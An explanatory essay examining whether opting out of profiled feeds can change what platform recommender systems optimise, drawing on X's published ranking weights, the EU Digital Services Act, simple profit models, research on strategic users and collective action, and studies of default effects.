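# Can user opt-outs check what recommender systems optimise?

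## What a ranking algorithm maximises and what an opt-out switches off

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees. Social platforms such as Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X use one to fill the main feed, because far more posts appear each day than anyone could read. The system scores each candidate post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Its ranking objective is the quantity that the platform builds and tunes it to maximise. On most large platforms, that objective is largely engagement, measured in clicks, likes, replies, shares, viewing time and return visits.

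The software uses a person's past behaviour to estimate how they will react to a post. European data protection law calls this profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Many platforms now let users opt out of the profiled ranking and see a feed in some other order, such as by time. European Union law requires the largest platforms to offer this opt-out. An opt-out changes the feed of the person who uses it, but it is less clear whether it also restrains what the platform pursues for everyone else. That depends on how the ranking works.

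### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published an unusually full account of a working system. In May, X (2026) released its code with a description of the "For You" feed, which users see by default when they open the app. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that on 13 August the company added its working weights, its filters and the code that trains and runs the ranking model. Other platforms' systems differ in the details but have much the same stages.

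The system first gathers candidate posts. On X, a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform. Phoenix turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, and retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's AI-assisted reading of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. Fifty remain after scoring and 35 reach the feed. The extra 15 allow for safety checks that remove some posts after ranking.

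Next, a neural network uses the user's engagement history to estimate the probability of each of many actions the user might take in response to a candidate post, such as liking it, replying to it, reposting it, following its author, blocking the author or reporting it. The May description lists fifteen such actions. Outside readers of later versions count more, though they disagree on how many. The network scores each post independently of the other candidates, so X can reuse scores for about three minutes when a user refreshes the feed.

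The system then combines each post's predictions into one score and sorts the posts by it. Finally, the platform logs what the user does and uses the log to update the user's history for later requests and to retrain the model. The log includes reactions only to posts that users were shown, so the model learns most about the kinds of post that earlier versions ranked highly.

### How the score sets the order

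Predictions alone do not produce an order. One post may be likelier to draw a like and another likelier to draw a reply, and the system needs a single number for each. X uses a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user takes action *i* on this post, and wᵢ is the weight the platform gives that action. Actions that count against a post, such as blocking its author, have negative weights.

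Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts even if the user and the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, post A has a predicted probability of 0.10 of a like, 0.02 of a reply and 0.30 of a long view. For post B, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.35. With weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 1 for a long view, A scores 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60 and B scores 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.35 = 1.00, so B comes first. With weights of 5, 1 and 1, A scores 0.50 + 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.82 and B scores 0.25 + 0.06 + 0.35 = 0.66, so A comes first. If the weight on a long view stays at 1, A leads whenever the weight on a like exceeds 1 plus 0.8 times the weight on a reply.

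Only the ratios between weights affect this order. Doubling every weight doubles every score and moves nothing.

The table gives some of X's weights. The August figures are from Antipov. The newer ones are from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 20 |
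| Share by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

The formula multiplies each of these weights by the probability that a particular viewer will take that action. It does not count likes or reports. A trade-press summary by Social Media Today mistakenly presented several of the weights as points per action, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, which is 234 divided by 0.5. According to a note that X's developers added to the code a day after the release, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a small weight on reports would have no visible effect. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the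 like term adds 0.025 to the score at the August weights and the report term subtracts about 0.012.

The weights also change often. By Mick's record, the penalty for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −53.07 in early November, before reaching its present value. The first two increases were exactly 10% and the latest was 5%, which looks more like staff adjusting the weight by hand than the output of a learning algorithm. Over the same months the weight on a like rose by 42%, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times, though it grew relative to shares and follows. The changes are larger over a longer period. A reply was worth 54 likes in Twitter's 2023 code, going by the figures in *What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm?* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. In the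 August code a reply has a weight of 5, ten times that of a like.

After computing the weighted sum, X applies further rules. Repeated posts by one author lose up to three quarters of their score, and posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter. The system can lift a little-seen post by a small author to around fifteenth place, and a last step spreads similar posts apart. These rules serve aims that the weighted sum does not capture, such as variety. In its May description, X says it removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, but this refers to the model's inputs, and people still choose the weights and the rules applied afterwards.

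Outsiders cannot confirm that the public code matches what X runs. One release lacked information on the training data and the final model, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*. The August release added the training code and synthetic data to try it with. Users' feeds provide some evidence of what X runs. Ziv Epstein, who co-authored a study that collected 715 American users' feeds in 2024, told 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that X ranks for engagement but does not treat all types of it equally. That fits a weighted sum but cannot confirm particular weights.

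### Training targets, score weights and launch metrics

When people say that an algorithm "optimises for engagement", they may have any of three things in mind, and each responds to different pressures.

The predictive model is trained to predict accurately. Usually, a model that gives an action probability *p* receives a penalty of −log *p* if the user takes the action and −log(1 − *p*) if the user does not. For example, a model that puts the chance of a reply at 0.06 receives a penalty of 2.81 if the reply comes and 0.06 if it does not. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. This target does not favour replies over likes, or more engagement over less, so a feed could use the same model to put the posts least likely to draw replies at the top.

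The preference enters through the score weights, and a company can change what the feed rewards by changing them. In July 2026, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced a boost for posts between people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, quotes the reason, that reply sections had come to feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the boost in the August code adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 for original posts by these mutual contacts. The higher the predicted probability that the user will reply, the more such a post gains.

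Managers use launch metrics to decide whether to release a change like this one to all users. Platforms commonly run an A/B test, in which a random group gets the new version, another group keeps the old one, and the company compares them on measures such as daily visits, time spent and advertising revenue. The results are hard to predict from published code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* gives an example from the 2023 code, which multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The gain in reach could be smaller or larger than that, because scores affect reach through a feedback loop between users and the algorithm. Only a test run by the company could measure the true effect.

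Where a platform works this way, the weights in use are largely those that did well on the launch metrics. If a company changed its weights but kept its metrics, successive tests would probably move the weights back towards those that score well on the metrics. A lasting change of objective would therefore probably require changing the launch metrics.

### What the user's controls reach

Platforms offer several kinds of control, and they act at different points in the process.

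| Control | What changes for the user | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profiled feed | The order no longer depends on predictions about this user | Ranking by general popularity |
| Chronological feed | Posts from followed accounts appear newest first, without a score | Logging of what the user does |
| Paused history | New behaviour stops entering the record behind the predictions | Profiled ranking from older data and other signals |
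| Reset | The predictions start again without the old record | Profiled ranking, which begins to learn afresh |
| Tuning control | The profiled ranking shows more or less of something | Profiled ranking with most of its weights as before |

Only the first two are opt-outs in the strict sense, because only they take the user out of the profiled ranking. A chronological feed is one type of non-profiled feed. According to Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, the version of X's chronological feed used in a 2023 experiment showed only posts from accounts that users follow, in the order they were posted. A list of followed accounts is personal data, but sorting their posts by time involves no prediction about the user.

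Other non-profiled feeds stay much closer to the ranking they replace. A platform can keep the same weights in its weighted sum but replace the probability that *this* user replies with the share of *all* users who reply. The resulting feed involves no profiling but still maximises engagement, though less precisely, so opting out of profiling does not always mean opting out of engagement ranking.

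No control in the table changes the training target, the score weights or the launch metrics for other users. A user who opts out no longer receives the profiled ranking, but everyone who has not opted out still does.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024 and covers services offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, describe its duties as layered. Some apply to every intermediary service, while others apply only to online platforms, which store what users post and spread it to the public. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from most of the platform duties. The heaviest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Three articles of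 the DSA concern the choice of feed.

Article 27 requires online platforms that use recommender systems to explain the main parameters of the ranking in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must state which criteria matter most, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. If a platform offers several ways to order items, it must let users choose one and change their choice at any time, through a control they can reach directly and easily from where the ranked items appear. The article does not require platforms to create such options.

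Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that does not rely on profiling as defined in Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation. That option need not be chronological or the default.

Article 25 bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lists practices on which the European Commission may issue guidance, including giving one choice more prominence than another and asking users again after they have already chosen. It does not apply to practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. Courts have begun to apply these articles to particular feeds.

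All three deal with information and choice, so a platform can satisfy them and still give a reply any weight it likes in its ranking. Separate DSA duties to assess and reduce systemic risks can cover the design of the ranking itself, but they apply whether or not any user opts out.

### Three meanings of "check"

An opt-out might check a recommender system by protecting the person who opts out. This is the most modest claim, and it can hold even if only one person does so. The replacement feed must really differ from the ranked one, and it must leave the user better off in well-being, in knowledge or in their own judgement. Someone who switches to a popularity feed that keeps the old weights may gain little beyond some privacy.

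A more ambitious claim is that opt-outs give the platform a reason to change its objective for everyone, including people who never open the settings. This can only happen through the launch metrics. Enough people must leave the ranked feed for the company to notice, and their leaving must harm the company in some way. The number who leave must also depend on how the platform ranks, because if the same people would opt out whatever the weights were, their leaving gives the company no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

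"Check" can also mean that users set the objective themselves. In the example of posts A and B, a user who cared more about likes than replies would enter 5, 1 and 1 and see A first. An ordinary opt-out lets the user decline the platform's score but not write another. Publishing the code doesn't let users set the objective either, because X still decides which changes to adopt. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that X's engineers would consider changes to the ranking code that outsiders submit, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

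## How opting out could change what the platform optimises

A platform changes its ranking for everyone only when the company sees a reason to, and users can give it one. People who leave the ranked feed may bring in less money. They also stop reacting to ranked posts, so the predictive model learns from a different mix of people. Those who stay can change their behaviour, alone or together, to influence what the system learns.

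In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between dissatisfied customers taking their business elsewhere (exit) and staying to press for something better (voice). Opting out of a ranked feed is a partial exit, because the user remains on the platform. Liking or skipping posts to steer the feed is closer to voice. Some people also intend exit as a message, though the company may see only that they have left. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to recommender systems, twelve participants had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer matched their interests, including one who wanted to "let the recommendation system cool down".

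### When lost revenue changes the best ranking

A small model shows when this loss would matter to the company. Let t stand for how hard the ranking pushes engagement, and let u(t) be uptake, the share of users who have opted out at that setting. A user on the ranked feed brings in v_A(t). A user who has left it brings in v_C, which the model treats as fixed. Average profit per user is

profit = (1 − u) × v_A + u × v_C

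The company wants the value of t at which profit peaks, so it needs the slope of profit as t rises. With a prime for the slope of each quantity, this is

slope = (1 − u) × v_A′ − u′ × (v_A − v_C)

The first term is the extra money that a slightly harder push earns from the people who stay. The second is the money lost on people the push drives out of the ranked feed, which is v_A − v_C per person. Profit is highest where the two terms are equal.

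Responsiveness, u′, is how much uptake changes when the ranking changes. If it is zero, the second term disappears, so the slope is zero only where v_A′ is zero, whatever the value of u. In that case, the company picks the ranking that earns the most from each remaining user, however many people have left.

Suppose v_A = 1 + 0.2t − 0.1t² and v_C = 0.5. Revenue from a user on the ranked feed rises with t to a peak of 1.1 at t = 1, then falls as the feed becomes tiresome. The table shows the company's best choice under four invented patterns of uptake.

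| Uptake | Best t for the company | Uptake at that t | Profit per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2% | 1.00 | 2% | 1.088 |
| Fixed at 24% | 1.00 | 24% | 0.956 |
| u = 0.02 + 0.1t | 0.68 | 8.8% | 1.038 |
| u = 0.02 + 0.05t | 0.84 | 6.2% | 1.060 |

When fixed uptake rises from 2% to 24%, the company loses 12% of its profit but doesn't change the ranking. In the third row, uptake responds to the ranking. The slope is zero when 0.146 − 0.236t + 0.03t² = 0, and the relevant solution is t ≈ 0.68. The company pushes engagement about a third less, even though under 9% of users have opted out.

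The level of uptake affects the best t only if people respond to the ranking. When they do, higher uptake lowers the best t somewhat, because it leaves fewer people from whom the platform can earn more by pushing harder. If uptake were 0.24 + 0.1t, the best t would fall further, to about 0.58.

The last row shows the effect of friction, the effort or loss of features that a design attaches to an option. Here friction halves the response to the ranking, and the best t rises back to 0.84. But if friction stopped only the 2% who would leave under any ranking, the best t would stay at about 0.68.

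In this example, the company also gains more profit by adding friction to the opt-out than by changing the ranking. If it keeps t at 1 and users respond as in the third row, 12% opt out and profit is 1.028 per user. Lowering t to its most profitable value raises profit by 0.010, while keeping the ranking unchanged and using friction to halve the response raises it by 0.030. A rule on interface design, such as Article 25 of the DSA, could therefore affect the ranking objective indirectly by preventing the company from choosing the more profitable option.

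A similar problem arises when a monopoly chooses a product's quality as well as its price. In a 1975 paper, Michael Spence argued that prices cannot convey how much quality is worth to inframarginal consumers, who would keep buying even if the product got somewhat worse. The monopolist learns from the consumers who are close to leaving. On a social platform, people who dislike the ranked feed but would never open the settings are inframarginal in the same sense, so their dislike could be intense and still have no effect on u′.

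### What the model assumes

These figures are illustrative, and other figures would make the effect stronger or weaker. The broad assumption that engagement brings in money is fairly safe. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. It describes total engagement as the platform's central business metric because all three of the platform's main sources of income depend on engagement.

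The example probably makes the gap between v_A and v_C too wide, since it assumes that the company loses more than half of a user's value when they leave the ranked feed. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users describe in their own words, cites company figures showing that a group Twitter kept on a chronological feed had about 38% fewer daily impressions, and that people with semi-chronological feeds spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Neither measure is revenue, but if revenue fell by about as much as time did on Facebook, v_C would be nearer 0.9 and the best t would be 0.89 instead of 0.68. If a company learns to sell more advertising in its chronological feed, the gap narrows further and the company loses less when users switch to that feed.

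The model also assumes that t does not affect v_C. This assumption fits a chronological feed better than a popularity feed that keeps the platform's engagement weights, because a harder push would also change what people who opted out see in the popularity feed.

More seriously, the model leaves out users who quit the platform altogether. If everyone who opts out in the third row quit instead, v_C would be zero and the best t would be 0.43. An opt-out that keeps these people on the platform at a value of 0.5 raises it to 0.68. Offering an opt-out can therefore weaken the pressure on the company to change its ranking when dissatisfied users would otherwise have left for good. Hirschman described a similar danger, in which a monopoly is content to lose its most demanding customers because it no longer has to deal with their complaints. If people would otherwise have put up with the ranked feed,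 an opt-out can strengthen the pressure, since it lets them reduce their value to the company.

The threat of quitting may do little to restrain a company. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side, and a platform that decides how many items to offer. In one version of the model, offering more items makes impulsive use more likely. A platform that maximises engagement would then be expected to keep adding items until one more would make the user quit. The number that is best for the user can be lower than the platform's, although the paper also gives an example in which it is higher.

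The effect of opting out also depends on rivals and on whether people come back. In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) model an app whose users drift away and may return. The probability that someone uses the app rises with their satisfaction so far, and a friction factor lowers it for those who have drifted away. The company's best choice of content depends on how strongly a small gain in satisfaction raises later use (the paper's "modified demand elasticity").

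In this model, making it harder for users to return can push the company towards better content, because it loses more revenue when someone leaves. Suppose the company discounts revenue by 10% per period, and better content raises a user's chance of staying from 50% to 60%. If people who have left are as likely to come back as others are to stay, the better content adds about 3% to the discounted value of the next visit. If they are only a tenth as likely to come back as others are to stay, it adds about 13%. An obstacle to returning can therefore have the opposite effect on the ranking from an obstacle to leaving. By the same logic, an opt-out that lasts until the user reverses it should restrain a company more than one that lapses when the app closes. Calvano and colleagues note that a more addictive rival also makes returning less likely, since people who switch to it seldom come back.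 Competition could therefore lead a company to invest in satisfaction, although the model defines satisfaction as whatever keeps people coming back, which may not be good for them.

Finally, the model assumes that the company knows u(t). In practice it would have to estimate responsiveness, most likely with an A/B test that gives some users a gentler ranking and compares how many in each group opt out. Such a test detects only people who react to their own feed before the test ends. A two-week test would miss someone who opts out after a year of mounting irritation. It would also miss the effect of a newspaper article about the platform, because people who opt out after reading it are equally likely to be in either group. The company could therefore measure a responsiveness of zero even if people were opting out because of the ranking's reputation.

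### What the model learns when people leave

A person who switches to a chronological feed stops supplying the reactions to ranked posts that train the predictive model. The company can still log what they do in the new feed and may train on that too, but if it trains only on the ranked feed, the model learns only from users who stayed. No study has measured how much opt-outs skew a live recommender this way, so the argument is inferred from how selection bias works.

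In a hypothetical group of 100 users who see equal numbers of argumentative posts, 80 reply to 10% of them and 20 reply to 2%, for an overall reply rate of 8.4%. If half of those 20 opt out, the rate among the remaining users rises to 9.1%. A model with little history on a new user would then start from an estimate closer to 9.1%, and because replies add to a post's score, it would rank argumentative posts slightly higher in that user's feed. The opt-outs would have made the ranked feed slightly worse by the standards of the people who left. If heavy repliers left instead, worn out by the arguments, the estimate would fall.

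The effect should be smaller for users with a long record, because the model relies more on their own past behaviour. It could be larger for groups with unusual tastes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) represents a recommender's data as a table of users and items, which the system completes from a limited sample by keeping only the strongest patterns. When a minority's preferences differ sharply from the majority's and the sample is too small, the system loses the minority's pattern and recommends popular items that its members do not much want. If members of that minority opted out, the pattern would weaken further, and those who stayed would get even less of what they like.

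The company's tests can have the same selection bias. If the company measures a new version only on people in the ranked feed, the sample no longer includes the users who most disliked earlier versions. If it measures all accounts, including those that have opted out, it can at least see the lost revenue.

*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) places data strikes, in which users deliberately withdraw their data, within research on data leverage. That research treats users' data as something they can withhold or alter to bargain with a company. An ordinary opt-out resembles a data strike but has no organisers or demands. Withholding data can make a model less accurate, but accuracy is only the training target. A company whose predictions got worse would have a reason to win back the data, but no particular reason to lower the weight it gives to replies.

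### Users who act for the algorithm's benefit

People who stay in the ranked feed can try to steer it. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of 100 American TikTok users, about 60% of whom took some action to shape their future feed. Some watched boring videos to the end because they wanted more videos in the same category. Others avoided topics that interested them. About 30% said they would change what they watched if TikTok had an incognito mode that didn't affect their recommendations. The respondents came from an online marketplace for paid tasks and were older than TikTok's typical audience.

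The survey accompanies a theoretical model in which a platform first observes what a new user consumes and then decides what to recommend. Users know this and plan ahead. The main example has three types of content: one for the majority, one for a minority, and a mainstream type that both groups usually enjoy. A minority user who watches mainstream videos risks looking like a majority user and losing the minority content later. If the future counts for twice as much as the present, minority users in the example avoid mainstream videos entirely, although they would like more than three quarters of them.

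This waste arises even though Haupt and colleagues assume that the platform wants exactly what its users want. Their example also gives an argument for a feed without profiling. If the platform recommended mainstream content to everyone, nobody would have to disguise their tastes, and when nearly everyone likes that content, the result is close to the best possible. The argument depends on almost everyone liking the same content, which is a stronger assumption for politics and news than for songs.

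In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested behaviour directly, rather than through a survey, with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, each of whom listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player chose every song at random, so any difference between groups had to come from what participants believed about the algorithm.

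The researchers told half the participants that their behaviour would produce personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that it would help to show what people in general like. Before the second session, they told one third of participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another third that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information.

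Participants who were told that likes mattered rated 2.9 more songs on average than those who were told nothing, while those told that listening time mattered rated 3.0 fewer. The first group averaged 11.7 songs and the second 6.4, a difference of about 80%, although the algorithm had not changed. Promising participants personal recommendations added 3.6 likes or dislikes and 3.0 quick skips.

Participants could have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that likes fell even though the message about listening time did not mention them, and that participants who expected recommendations also clicked more on player controls that no instruction mentioned. Both points are persuasive. It is less clear how far the result applies to social media, where nobody gives users a description of the algorithm and people have habits formed over years. In a survey after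 the experiment, about 47% of participants described steering algorithms in their daily lives, but ChatGPT classified the free-text answers behind that figure, and the result varied widely between runs.

The most important consequence for the ranking objective is that users' efforts to correct their feeds can mislead the company's tests. Cen and colleagues point out that a new version of the feed may draw more likes than the old one because people like its recommendations less and are pressing the button more often to correct them. A company that takes the extra likes as a sign that people prefer the new version would then mistake complaints for success. In the weighted sum, the user's effort changes the predicted probabilities for that user but not the weights.

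The company may not lose out either, at least at first. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), an earlier theoretical paper, proves that in its model a platform with a fixed algorithm never earns less from strategic users than from naive ones. But if the company changes the algorithm, it may mispredict how users will behave, because its data came from people adapting to the old one.

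### Coordinated groups

One person's data is a tiny part of what a large platform trains on, so a user who steers alone changes little beyond their own feed, but a group can do more. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, consider a fraction α of a population whose members agree to alter their data in the same way. In the simplest case, members add a signal to their texts, such as an unusual character, and give those texts a chosen label. The group succeeds if the trained model later gives that label to other texts with the signal.

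For a perfectly trained classifier, the success rate S satisfies

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, and Δ measures how strongly that data favours some other label. When the signal is rare, little ordinary data links it to another label, so a small group is enough. If one text in a thousand has the signal and Δ is 0.5, about 0.5% of the population can guarantee a success rate of 90%. The bound also has a term for imperfectly trained models, and Hardt and colleagues corrected that term in a 2024 revision.

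They tested the theory on 29,783 CVs from a freelancing platform by training a language model to tag each CV with up to ten skills. Over more than 2,000 training runs, groups that changed both text and tags controlled the model's output with well under 0.5% of the data, fewer than 125 CVs. Groups that could change only the text needed about 10% of the CVs in the skill category they targeted, and even then could not reliably make that skill the model's first choice. Success also fell when the model had less training, as the theory predicts.

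Playlist recommendation is closer to a feed. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, took a model that the streaming service Deezer had used to suggest the next songs for a playlist, and trained it on a public set of one million Spotify playlists. They simulated fans who each add the same new song to one of their own playlists to get the system to recommend it to people outside the group.

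The effect depended almost entirely on where the fans put the song. Small groups that always used the same position, such as the first or fourth, gained nothing. One method that worked was to put the song straight after the rarest song in each playlist, because the training data contains so few examples of what follows a rare song that one new example can outweigh the rest. A group with 0.025% of the playlists could get the song recommended up to 25 times as often as its share of the training data would suggest, and 40 times as often as an average song that was equally common in the data. Larger groups did better by placing the song just before the most popular songs in their playlists. Members need to know which songs are rare, but they can estimate this from play counts on Spotify's website. Using copied play counts, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the effect it would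 have had with full information.

These multiples start from a very small base. Twenty-five times 0.025% is about 0.6%, so the song reached roughly one playlist in 160. That could greatly increase an unknown artist's income, but almost nobody else would notice. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also found that the quality of the recommendations barely changed, which they consider an advantage because other listeners lose little. But the company loses little too, so although the fans improved one song's position under the existing objective, they gave the company no reason to reconsider that objective.

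Later work suggests that a group's influence depends on more than its size. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) observes that earlier studies assume a single group and consider only its size, although members' own histories and the presence of rival groups could also matter. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that success also depends on how accurately members carry out the plan, so organisers may do better to train a small group well than to recruit a large one. In the simulations of *CoSimRec* (2026), the effect of coordinated activity varied with the dataset and the recommender, and the results suggest that coordination has more influence when its pattern matches signals that raise an item's ranking.

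Groups also have to form. Hardt and colleagues adapt a classic argument by the economist Mancur Olson, in which a member gives up c to join, while someone who stays out still enjoys a share γ of the group's success S. A self-interested person would join only if S exceeds c / (1 − γ). If c is 0.1 and outsiders enjoy 80% of the benefit, the group must already have a success rate above 0.5. If outsiders enjoy 95%, the threshold is 2, which no success rate can reach. A better ranking objective would benefit almost everyone on the ranked feed, whether or not they had helped to bring it about, so a group seeking one would be hard to form. People can opt out without organising, because each person gets a different feed at once. But those who opt out for that reason are not trying to change the objective, and they will not benefit from later improvements to a ranked feed they no longer use.

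In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. The researchers also modelled movements that promote material their members believe an algorithm is suppressing, such as books by marginalised authors. In the model, members of the majority engage with a niche item more than their own taste would lead them to. If they do this enough, the system learns the minority's pattern and recommends the item to the people who want it, but if they do it too much, the system classifies them as members of the minority and their own recommendations get worse. In a test on data from Goodreads, a site where readers log books, niche readers got better recommendations, but the simulated movement included 80% of the readers who mainly followed the 30 most popular books.

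In the same model, a company that values engagement gains when such a movement succeeds, because members who meant to protest against the algorithm have added interactions they would not otherwise have made. Someone who opts out at least withholds that engagement.

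## What studies of defaults predict about opt-outs

An opt-out puts pressure on a platform only if people who dislike the ranked feed leave it. Research on other kinds of choice suggests that many will not. People tend to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing, even when switching is easy, which researchers call the default effect. Social platforms generally make the ranked feed the default, so this effect tends to keep people on it.

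### Why people stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) sets out three proposed causes of default effects. The first is effort, since changing a setting takes time and thought, and people may ask only whether the default is good enough, without comparing it with the alternatives. The second is implied endorsement, where people take the default as advice from whoever chose it. The third is endowment, where people treat the current option as already theirs and judge the alternatives by what they would lose, and losses usually weigh more than equal gains.

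All three causes could apply to a feed. A user may not bother to look for the switch, may assume that the platform chose the ranked feed because it works best, or may not want to give up a feed shaped by years of their own activity. These causes call for different remedies, since a more prominent switch reduces effort but does little for someone who believes the ranked feed is better. Endorsement also depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them, so users who distrust a platform should be less likely to keep its default setting.

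### Pensions and organ donation

In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared employees who joined an American company before and after it began to enrol new staff automatically in its 401(k), a workplace savings plan. Employees were free to choose under both systems. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) cites this study and later ones as showing that automatic enrolment can raise participation among new employees by more than fifty percentage points. About three quarters of participants at first keep both the default contribution and the default investments.

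The gap in participation between automatic and voluntary enrolment narrows with time. In *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2005) describe three companies where participation under automatic enrolment exceeded 85% however long people had worked there. Without automatic enrolment, participation was between 26% and 43% after six months and between 57% and 69% after three years. Many employees who wanted a pension took years to sign up for one. If feeds are similar, uptake measured soon after a platform introduces an opt-out will understate how many people eventually use it.

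Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found an even larger gap in 2003 when they compared organ donor registration in European countries. Where people had to opt in, between 4% and 28% were registered donors. Where the law presumed consent unless people opted out, the figure ranged from 86% to almost 100%. The Netherlands, an opt-in country of 15.8 million people, sent more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register, but the consent rate did not change.

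Countries differ in many ways besides their defaults, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people. Among those who had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors. Among those who had to opt out, 82% remained donors, and among those who had to choose with no default, 79% agreed. Participants could change their answer with one click, so physical effort explains little of the difference. The no-default group's answers suggest that most participants favoured donation and that the opt-in result understated that support.

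The effect on actual donations was much smaller. Presumed consent was associated with a rise of about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, after adjustment for differences such as religion and transplant facilities. According to a later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), presumed consent is one of many factors, including investment in health care infrastructure. A new default for feeds could likewise change people's settings more than it changes what they read, if they can still open the ranked feed at any time.

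Active choice, in which everyone has to pick an option, is an alternative to both kinds of default. Carroll and colleagues studied a large American financial company that had introduced active choice by accident. Until November 1997, it required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan. Only about 5% failed to return it in time. The company then moved to a telephone system, which employees called only if they wanted to enrol.

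Carroll and colleagues compared people who joined in the first seven months of 1997, when the form was compulsory, with those who joined in the same months of 1998. The form raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points. Three months after joining, the 1997 group were saving at rates that the 1998 group would have taken thirty months to reach. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of compulsory choice from that of replacing paper with a telephone line. But other changes made the plan more attractive in 1998, so the true effect of the form may be larger.

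In the accompanying theoretical model, compulsory choice works best when people differ widely in what suits them and tend to put decisions off. A default works better when people know too little to choose well. Feed users probably fit both descriptions, because their tastes vary a lot but few have compared the ranked feed with another long enough to know which they prefer.

### How large an effect to expect

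Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, from studies that compared an opt-in with an opt-out. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely. Forty-six showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two showed the reverse.

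To explain the variation, two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design involved effort, endorsement and endowment. Effects were larger where endorsement or endowment was stronger, while effort made no measurable difference. But few of the studies had varied effort much. Real institutions vary it a lot, as Chile did when it replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. The finding therefore gives little reason to think a hard-to-find switch would be harmless.

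The average may also be too high because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for this bias and found, if anything, a shortage of large effects, though they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary so much. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed more than 400 effects of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave the options and incentives much as they were. After they corrected for publication bias, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. The average for the category that includes defaults fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and the evidence did not settle whether that average was zero.

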